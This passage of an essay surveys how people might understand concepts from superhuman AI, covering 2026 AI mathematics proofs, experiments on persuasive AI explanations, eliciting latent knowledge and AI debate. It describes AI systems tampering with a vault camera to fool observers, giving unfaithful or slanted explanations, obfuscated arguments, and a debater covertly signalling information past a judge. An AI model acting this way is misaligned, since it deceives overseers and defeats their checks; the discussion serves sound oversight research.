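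So a group of leading specialists needed about three weeks to extract an idea that they could then explain to colleagues in two hours. Much of the delay came from the AI's writing, and a better explanation might have avoided most of it. When Anthropic's model supplied the crucial idea for a faster solution to 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, the company paid two human experts to write a digested version before it published anything. This shortens the wait for most readers, but it lets a company choose who gets to understand a discovery first. OpenAI's mathematical advisory panel objected to such choices, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. The panel wanted companies to put results in public repositories and pay experts to analyse them.

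### Fluids, quantum fields and finite groups

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. A much simpler equation shows what this means. If a quantity x starts at 1 and always grows at the rate x², then x = 1/(1 − t). It reaches 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and it becomes infinite at time 1. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a fluid can blow up under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*

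People took longer than that to work out how the proof related to other work. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the same problem with AI help, and Scientific American reported that OpenAI's proof followed a method similar to theirs. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by the software developer Willison that the two sides' proofs differ significantly. On 20 November, about ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup with no outside force, as Terence Tao reported on his blog. They clearly understand this kind of argument well, but they had started before OpenAI published, so their speed is a poor guide to how long other mathematicians would need.

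The quantum Yang–Mills proof, which OpenAI announced on the same day as the ETH refutation, also had an unusually well-prepared audience. Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had calculated with it for decades, but nobody had proved that the quantum theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five experts led by the Nobel laureate David Gross reviewed the proof and accepted it in November, within about five weeks. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues said that the proof rests on earlier human work that had not received proper credit. Experts could judge the proof so fast partly because it built on that work. Accepting a proof also requires less than learning a new concept from it, and physicists already had the concept of a Yang–Mills field.

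AI's contribution to the classification of the finite simple groups was almost entirely checking. These groups are the building blocks of symmetry, much as prime numbers are for whole numbers. Human mathematicians had already classified them in a proof of about 15,000 pages. In October the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents had taken 24 days to turn the whole proof into a form that a computer could check. The work exposed some errors, mostly minor, but its purpose wasn't to give people new concepts.

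Long before AI, mathematicians had produced proofs too long for one reader. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to 15,000 pages, or 6 million words at 400 words a page. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take 400 hours, or ten working weeks, and understanding it would take far longer. Specialists divided up the proof and trusted each other's parts. People might treat a very long AI proof the same way, if it divides into parts that someone can understand.

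### Understanding as the aim of mathematics

Many mathematicians would judge all these results by what people learned from them. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but regarded solutions as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They thought AI companies were harming mathematics by racing to solve famous problems as benchmarks.

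The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which thousands of mathematicians have signed, had taken a similar position in June. It holds that proofs should give people an understanding of why a conclusion is true, as well as certainty that it is, and warns that automation could permanently erase a broader understanding of the field. Michael Harris, a member of the group that wrote the declaration, argues in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding.

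Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls understanding the product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs its residue. He argues that checking a proof takes less effort than the rest of the job, which is reading it, relating it to other work, repairing it, teaching it and making it something others can build on. He expects the rest to take years. OpenAI seems to accept some of this division of labour. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, it asks mathematicians to put its AI proofs in context and develop the ideas behind them.

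After October, Collas's "years" looks too long for some results, since specialists were teaching the Unique Games proof within a month. But besides following an argument, he means learning to recognise which definitions and questions are worth pursuing, which he thinks is the scarce skill. A few weeks of papers can't show whether people have learned that from the AI's work. Mathematicians took generations to see everything calculus was good for.

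The *Leiden Declaration*'s warning about losing understanding could matter more for how long the gap lasts. Moshkovitz could make sense of a strange proof because she had spent 17 years on the problem, including many failed attempts. If AI systems solve the problems that young mathematicians would have learned from, there may be fewer people like her in 20 years. The same AI proof would then take longer to explain.

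### Biology and physics

Biology has had a superhuman AI for years, but no similar burst of explanation has followed. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the small molecules it is made of. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that, unlike AlphaGo and AlphaZero, AlphaFold has not yet given people new intuitions. Biologists routinely use its predictions, but people haven't learned to look at a sequence and see how the protein will fold.

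One possible reason is that there is no short idea to learn. A protein with 300 amino acids has 44,850 pairs that might attract, repel or get in the way of each other, and its shape depends on many of them at once. Another is that nobody has tried hard enough. AlphaFold's predictions come without explanations, and a biologist who can get the shape from a computer in minutes has little reason to practise guessing it. Brinkmann and colleagues give AlphaFold as an example of a discovery that remains a tool, but they didn't test whether biologists could learn from it.

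In physics, too, prediction has often come before understanding. Ancient astronomers knew that 19 years is almost exactly 235 lunar months, so they could predict the Moon's phases without knowing what made it move. Johannes Kepler later found that the square of a planet's year, measured in Earth years, equals the cube of its average distance from the Sun, measured in multiples of Earth's distance. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, so its year should last √(1.524³), or about 1.88 Earth years, and it does. Isaac Newton then explained Kepler's formula by deriving it from his theory of gravity.

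Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* that the most visible uses of AI in physics have moved away from producing explicit theories. Early programs searched data for formulas like Kepler's. Newer systems such as GraphCast, which forecasts the weather, often predict better than older methods but provide no such theory. If this continues, people will get excellent predictions from AI but few new concepts. Shalyt and colleagues attribute the trend to what researchers choose to build and reward, so it isn't inevitable.

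Shalyt and colleagues also raise a more troubling possibility, which they call provocative. Some AI discoveries might rely on new kinds of mathematics that AI systems could communicate to each other but not to humans. Insisting on human understanding might then only slow progress, and people might even find it hard to tell that an important discovery had taken place. Shalyt and colleagues don't have an example, and their list of new mathematical frameworks in physics, such as calculus, has only a question mark under those discovered by AI. The Unique Games proof gives some reason for caution about their idea, because its construction seemed alien to a leading expert, yet she was teaching it less than a month later. But the proof used mathematics of a kind she knew, and a whole new framework could be much harder to understand.

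### Social strategy

Manheim's most worrying example is an AI far better than people at influencing people. It might arrange events in politics or business so that they turn out as it intended, for reasons nobody else could follow. Since nobody can list every possible conversation, such an AI would need deep insight rather than exhaustive search.

People would probably learn such insights slowly, because a diplomat can't repeat a negotiation to compare openings the way a chess player can try a new idea in a hundred games. If the AI advises one side to make an early concession and the peace deal holds, the concession may have helped or made no difference, and diplomacy has no equivalent of Lean to check which is true.

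Explaining a social strategy can also stop it from working. Suppose an AI notices that a company's buyers always accept the third offer on a Friday afternoon. It can explain this in one sentence, but once the buyers hear it, they will stop doing it. The AI's advantage would then depend on finding new patterns faster than people learn about the old ones. Many of its insights might be easy to understand but of little use once they became common knowledge.

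### When concepts arrive faster than people learn them

The same problem can arise in a subject where every concept is easy to explain. Suppose an AI produces 20 new concepts a month and the people in a field can learn five. After a year the AI has produced 240 concepts and people have learned 60, so 180 are waiting. Each may take less than a week to learn, but if people learn them in the order they were produced, a concept produced at the end of the year will wait 180 ÷ 5 = 36 months.

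| New concepts a month | Concepts people absorb a month | Waiting after a year | Further wait for the newest concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 180 | 36 months |
| 20 | 10 | 120 | 12 months |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | None |
| 40 | 10 | 360 | 36 months |

The length of the wait depends on whether AI speeds up people's learning more than it speeds up the production of new concepts. AI tutors that doubled people's learning speed would cut the wait from three years to one, but if better AI also doubled the number of new concepts, the wait would go back to three years. AI is already speeding up both in mathematics, where an OpenAI model wrote a proof and Moshkovitz used Astra to understand it.

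If each of the 372 results in the 6 October release needed three weeks of one specialist's time, the total would be 1,116 weeks, or more than 21 years of work. Specialists can work in parallel, so the whole batch might take a month if there were enough of them. But for some problems, only a handful of people in the world know the subject well enough, and the same few people may be the best readers for several results.

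Counting results probably exaggerates the backlog of concepts. Several proofs may use the same new idea, and others, like the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, may contain hardly any new ideas. People also don't have to learn concepts in the order they arrive. If 10 of the 240 concepts matter far more than the rest, people could learn those in two months and leave most of the others to the AI. They would need a way to identify those 10, and they might have to rely on the AI's judgment. Some important concepts may also depend on several less important ones that people had planned to skip.

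A queue like this can form even if the AI is superhuman only in speed and humans could easily understand every concept. Whether the wait matters depends on what happens in the meantime. A commenter replying to Manheim imagined a war between 16th-century Britain and the modern United States. Someone could probably teach the British how a nuclear weapon works, but the war would end long before they had learned it.

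## Whether a listener can tell a true explanation from a persuasive one

People who rely on an AI to tell them which concepts are worth learning also need to know when they have learned one. An explanation can easily leave them feeling that they understand a concept when they don't. The AI may have simplified the explanation until it is false, or the explanation may have nothing to do with how the AI reached its answer.

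### Feeling that one understands

Most people think they know how a toilet works until someone asks them to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people overestimate their grasp of mechanisms more than their other abilities, such as recalling a film. The illusion may get worse as AI makes information easier to find, because people tend to feel they know whatever they could quickly look up.

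Even a true and clear explanation can leave people with an illusion of understanding. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) reports that scientifically accurate videos can lead learners to overestimate how much they have understood. In a study by Chromik and colleagues, described in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), people felt they understood an AI system after reading explanations of it but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

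People may not notice when their understanding gets worse, either. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) found that people's predictions of a system that judged the sentiment of sentences got worse, but they felt as able to predict it as before. The researchers suspect that people's own opinions of the sentences made them feel that they understood the system. A superhuman concept that resembles a familiar one could give people a similar false sense of understanding. A plumber can correct someone's mistake about how toilets work, but perhaps only the AI could correct a mistake about its concept.

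### Whether explanations improve people's judgment

Several recent experiments have tested whether AI explanations help people spot wrong answers or just make them more willing to agree. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates science and maths problems that most of them could not solve, taken from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and judged which were correct. The five groups of 25 people each saw a different kind of explanation.

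| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. That conclusion seems too strong for reasoning text, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only two. But only explanations with arguments both for and against an answer clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers. With about 200 judgments per group, differences of six or seven points in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance.

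A larger, preregistered experiment gives less reason for optimism. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and most also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but they made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

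In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations helped people judge an AI's answers to logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and overruled 27.5% of its wrong ones. With an AI-written explanation, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, though people still missed more than half of the errors.

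The difference probably arises because a reader can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question itself, but has no such way to check a story about why a particular student will fail. A result from *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) is consistent with this. In its question-answering experiment, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between people's own answers and the AI's by 12%.

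The evidence on whether explanations inflate people's confidence is also mixed. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. But in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their decisions averaged between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 whether or not they saw an explanation. None of these experiments involved a superhuman concept, which would probably be harder to check than an LSAT argument.

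### Simplified, invented and unwilling explanations

Physics teachers often tell beginners that a pendulum takes the same time to swing back and forth however wide the swing. For a one-metre pendulum the time is about 2.0 seconds, and the rule is very accurate for swings of a few degrees, but if the pendulum starts out horizontal, it takes about 2.4 seconds. The rule is a simplification if the teacher adds "for small swings" and false otherwise. Students who have seen only small swings won't notice the error. An AI that shortens an explanation to suit its listeners could mislead them in the same way, and there might be no human who knows where the explanation stops being accurate.

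An explanation can also be true without being the AI's real reason, and models' written reasoning often leaves out what influenced their answers. Readers are unlikely to notice. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people rated unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as genuine ones when they saw one at a time. How much this matters depends on what the listener wants. A doctor learning to recognise tumours can use any true explanation that works, but someone trying to learn the AI's own concept, or to predict what the AI will do next, needs the AI's real reason.

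The AI must also be willing to explain. Kim and colleagues propose learning from a model through conversation, which depends on the model cooperating, and they accept that this may not suit a deceptive one. In 2025 they thought most advanced models were still cooperative enough for people to use the opportunity to catch up. They also suggest questioning a model while changing its internal workings, much as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A lying model would have to keep its story consistent with what researchers could see inside it, so this method could catch some lies. It would work less well for a concept the researchers couldn't recognise in the model's internals.

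### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even an AI that isn't trying to deceive anyone might learn to tell people what they would believe anyway. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, uses a camera's footage and a proposed plan to predict what the camera will show next. The AI then chooses plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. But many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the footage still looked perfect.

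To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. An obvious way to extract this knowledge is to train another part, the reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the training answers for simple cases in which they are sure what happened.

Two different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. If people label 1,000 simple cases correctly, both reporters score 1,000. If people mislabel ten of them, the human simulator copies the mistakes and still scores 1,000, while the direct translator scores 990. But if the AI later swaps the diamond for a fake that people can't detect,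 the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

A human simulator asked to explain a new concept would presumably give the explanation that people find most natural. That explanation might well sound clearer than the true one, because it would use only ideas people already have.

A larger conceptual gap makes the problem worse. Christiano and colleagues show why by proposing fixes and looking for ways each could fail. In one fix, some people operate the vault and try to fool others, then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but the observers check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and find nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates these observers gets the answer wrong, so training discourages the imitation.

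But a reporter that imitates an ideal human observer, one who checks all 100 weaknesses, would still pass. It would give a wrong answer only if the AI used a weakness that no human could think of, such as a transistor effect that depends on unknown physics. So better human labels can expose a bad reporter only within the limits of human understanding. The more the AI knows beyond those limits, the more chances the reporter has to be wrong without anyone finding out.

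One reply is that AI assistants could move the limits by teaching people the missing science. Christiano and colleagues object that training a network to predict something may take much less computing than finding an explanation that people can follow. For example, a future version of AlphaFold might take far less computing to train than a system that could explain why each protein folds as it does. People would then fall behind again unless they devoted much more computing to explanation than to prediction.

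Another reply is to search directly for the change in people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. But the best model may have no item for "diamond", so people who adopted it might be unable to say whether the diamond was in the vault. Christiano and colleagues hope that people who studied such a model would eventually see how its parts match familiar things, and that their understanding might "click into place". People can have that feeling when they are wrong, though, and Christiano and colleagues want a procedure that would show the match was correct.

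Solving a narrower problem may be enough. Christiano and colleagues focus on plain questions with clear answers, because people can reject a plan once they know that the diamond will be gone, even if they never understand how the AI would remove it. Answering such questions requires much less of an AI than teaching its concepts. They also reject any fix that could fail in some conceivable case, so their argument doesn't show that ordinary training will produce a human simulator. With a weak superintelligence, there should be fewer cases in which a human simulator could be wrong without people noticing.

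### Testing the listener on new cases

The most direct way to test whether someone has learned a concept is to give them problems that the explanation didn't cover. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, proposes judging an AI's explanation by whether it enables scientists to make correct predictions, design experiments or solve problems that they couldn't before. This applies Michie's standard for ultra-strong machine learning to science. Fluent text can fail such a test, as the machine-written lessons did in the trial by Ai and colleagues.

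The test needs enough questions to rule out luck. Someone guessing on yes-or-no questions will get at least 8 out of 10 right about 5% of the time, but at least 16 out of 20 only about 0.6% of the time.

A test of an explanation also needs questions that someone who believed a false explanation would get wrong. A student of phlogiston would correctly predict that a candle will go out in a closed jar. Burning magnesium is a better test, because the theory implies that the metal loses something as it burns, but the ash weighs more than the metal did. Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that every scientific explanation is incomplete, so people should try to refute their explanations instead of expecting complete ones. He recommends preregistration, in which researchers commit to their predictions before they see the results.

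A good test result shows that the listener can use the concept in cases like those tested, but not that the explanation was the AI's real reason. The correct answers must also come from a source other than the AI, or the test may show only that the listener agrees with it. King points out that science has an advantage here, since nature doesn't try to deceive anyone. The method therefore works well for chess, mechanics and much of laboratory science, but badly for slow-acting treatments and political strategies.

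Researchers can also test an explanation without a human listener. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, suggests having a model that predicts planetary positions also output the rule behind its predictions, for example as a program. Researchers could then run the program on new data, where a rule that only sounded right would soon give wrong positions. The approach is meant for subjects with compact rules, so it would be much less useful for a concept with thousands of interacting conditions.

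### Proof without understanding

In mathematics, people can be almost certain that an AI's result is true without trusting the AI or understanding its argument, because a proof checker such as Lean rejects a faulty step however persuasive it is. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, call a result that has passed only this kind of check "verified" and not yet "understood". They say mathematicians understand a proof when they can explain its key ideas, criticise them and apply its methods to new problems without the machine. Many of the AI proofs released in autumn 2026 were verified well before they were understood.

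Mathematicians faced a milder version of this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their computer checked more cases than any person could. According to Heidari and Mohseni, mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed the overall strategy and could understand the program. An AI may produce a proof without a strategy that any human understands.

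Heidari and Mohseni want researchers to state in their papers whether any human can explain why a result found by AI holds. They also want researchers to say when an argument depends on unexplained results, which would keep people from mistaking a growing number of verified results for growing understanding.

Even the certainty has limits, because Lean checks the formal statement, which may not mean what people think. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a bank account can never go below zero and records the balance as a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0. Lean would accept a proof that the balance never goes below zero, but the real account could still be overdrawn. Lean also doesn't check the English explanation an AI gives with its proof, so the explanation could be misleading even if the proof is correct. And in physics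 or biology, as King notes, a proof shows what follows from a model but not whether the model describes the world.

### Debate between AI systems

For claims that nobody can prove formally or test quickly, researchers have proposed having two AIs argue in front of a human judge. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one AI has written a large change to a program, and a second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value. The two argue about smaller and smaller details until they disagree only about which version of a software library the live system uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

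A dishonest debater can make an argument whose flaw is too hard to find. Suppose it argues for a false claim in 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater may know that the claim is false, but if it picks a step to challenge at random, it has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the error. This is called the obfuscated-arguments problem, and it has already arisen in experiments. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) notes that an argument that is quick to produce could take exponentially long to refute.

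In prover-estimator debate, the honest side no longer has to find the flaw:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover chooses one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They debate that smaller claim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge.

With the false 1,000-step argument, the estimator can assign a small probability of error to each of many steps. The prover can't locate the flaw either, so it can't reliably pick out a probability that is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computing. They have since corrected an error in how an early version of their main theorem defined stability.

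However, the method also rejects some true arguments. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps, all of which must be right. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 90% chance, but at 99% per step it has only about a 37% chance. A judge can hardly tell 99% from 99.9% on a question of medicine or policy, so the method accepts only stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on such small differences. An honest prover can still win if it finds a stable argument for the same claim, such as one supported by many separate tests, none of them essential.

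Debate can at best show that a claim is probably true, and only when the argument breaks down into pieces that a person can judge. If even the smallest pieces depend on a concept that the judge lacks, the judge has no good way to decide between the debaters. Christiano and colleagues thought that even if debate worked as intended, it would not be enough to elicit latent knowledge in the worst case, because people would still lack some of what the AI knows.

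A correct verdict also doesn't guarantee a fair picture of the subject. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), Holland, Zhu and Xue point out that a debater can often choose among many accurate, winning arguments. An AI correctly arguing that a drug is safe, for example, could use only the true arguments that also make a rival company look bad. In their mathematical model, a debater shifts its probability estimates slightly to convey information about a separate yes-or-no question, while staying accurate enough to win. The amount it conveys can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes checking for shifts that persist over several rounds, which makes the tactic harder to use but gives the judge more work and doesn't rule out every way of slanting a true explanation.
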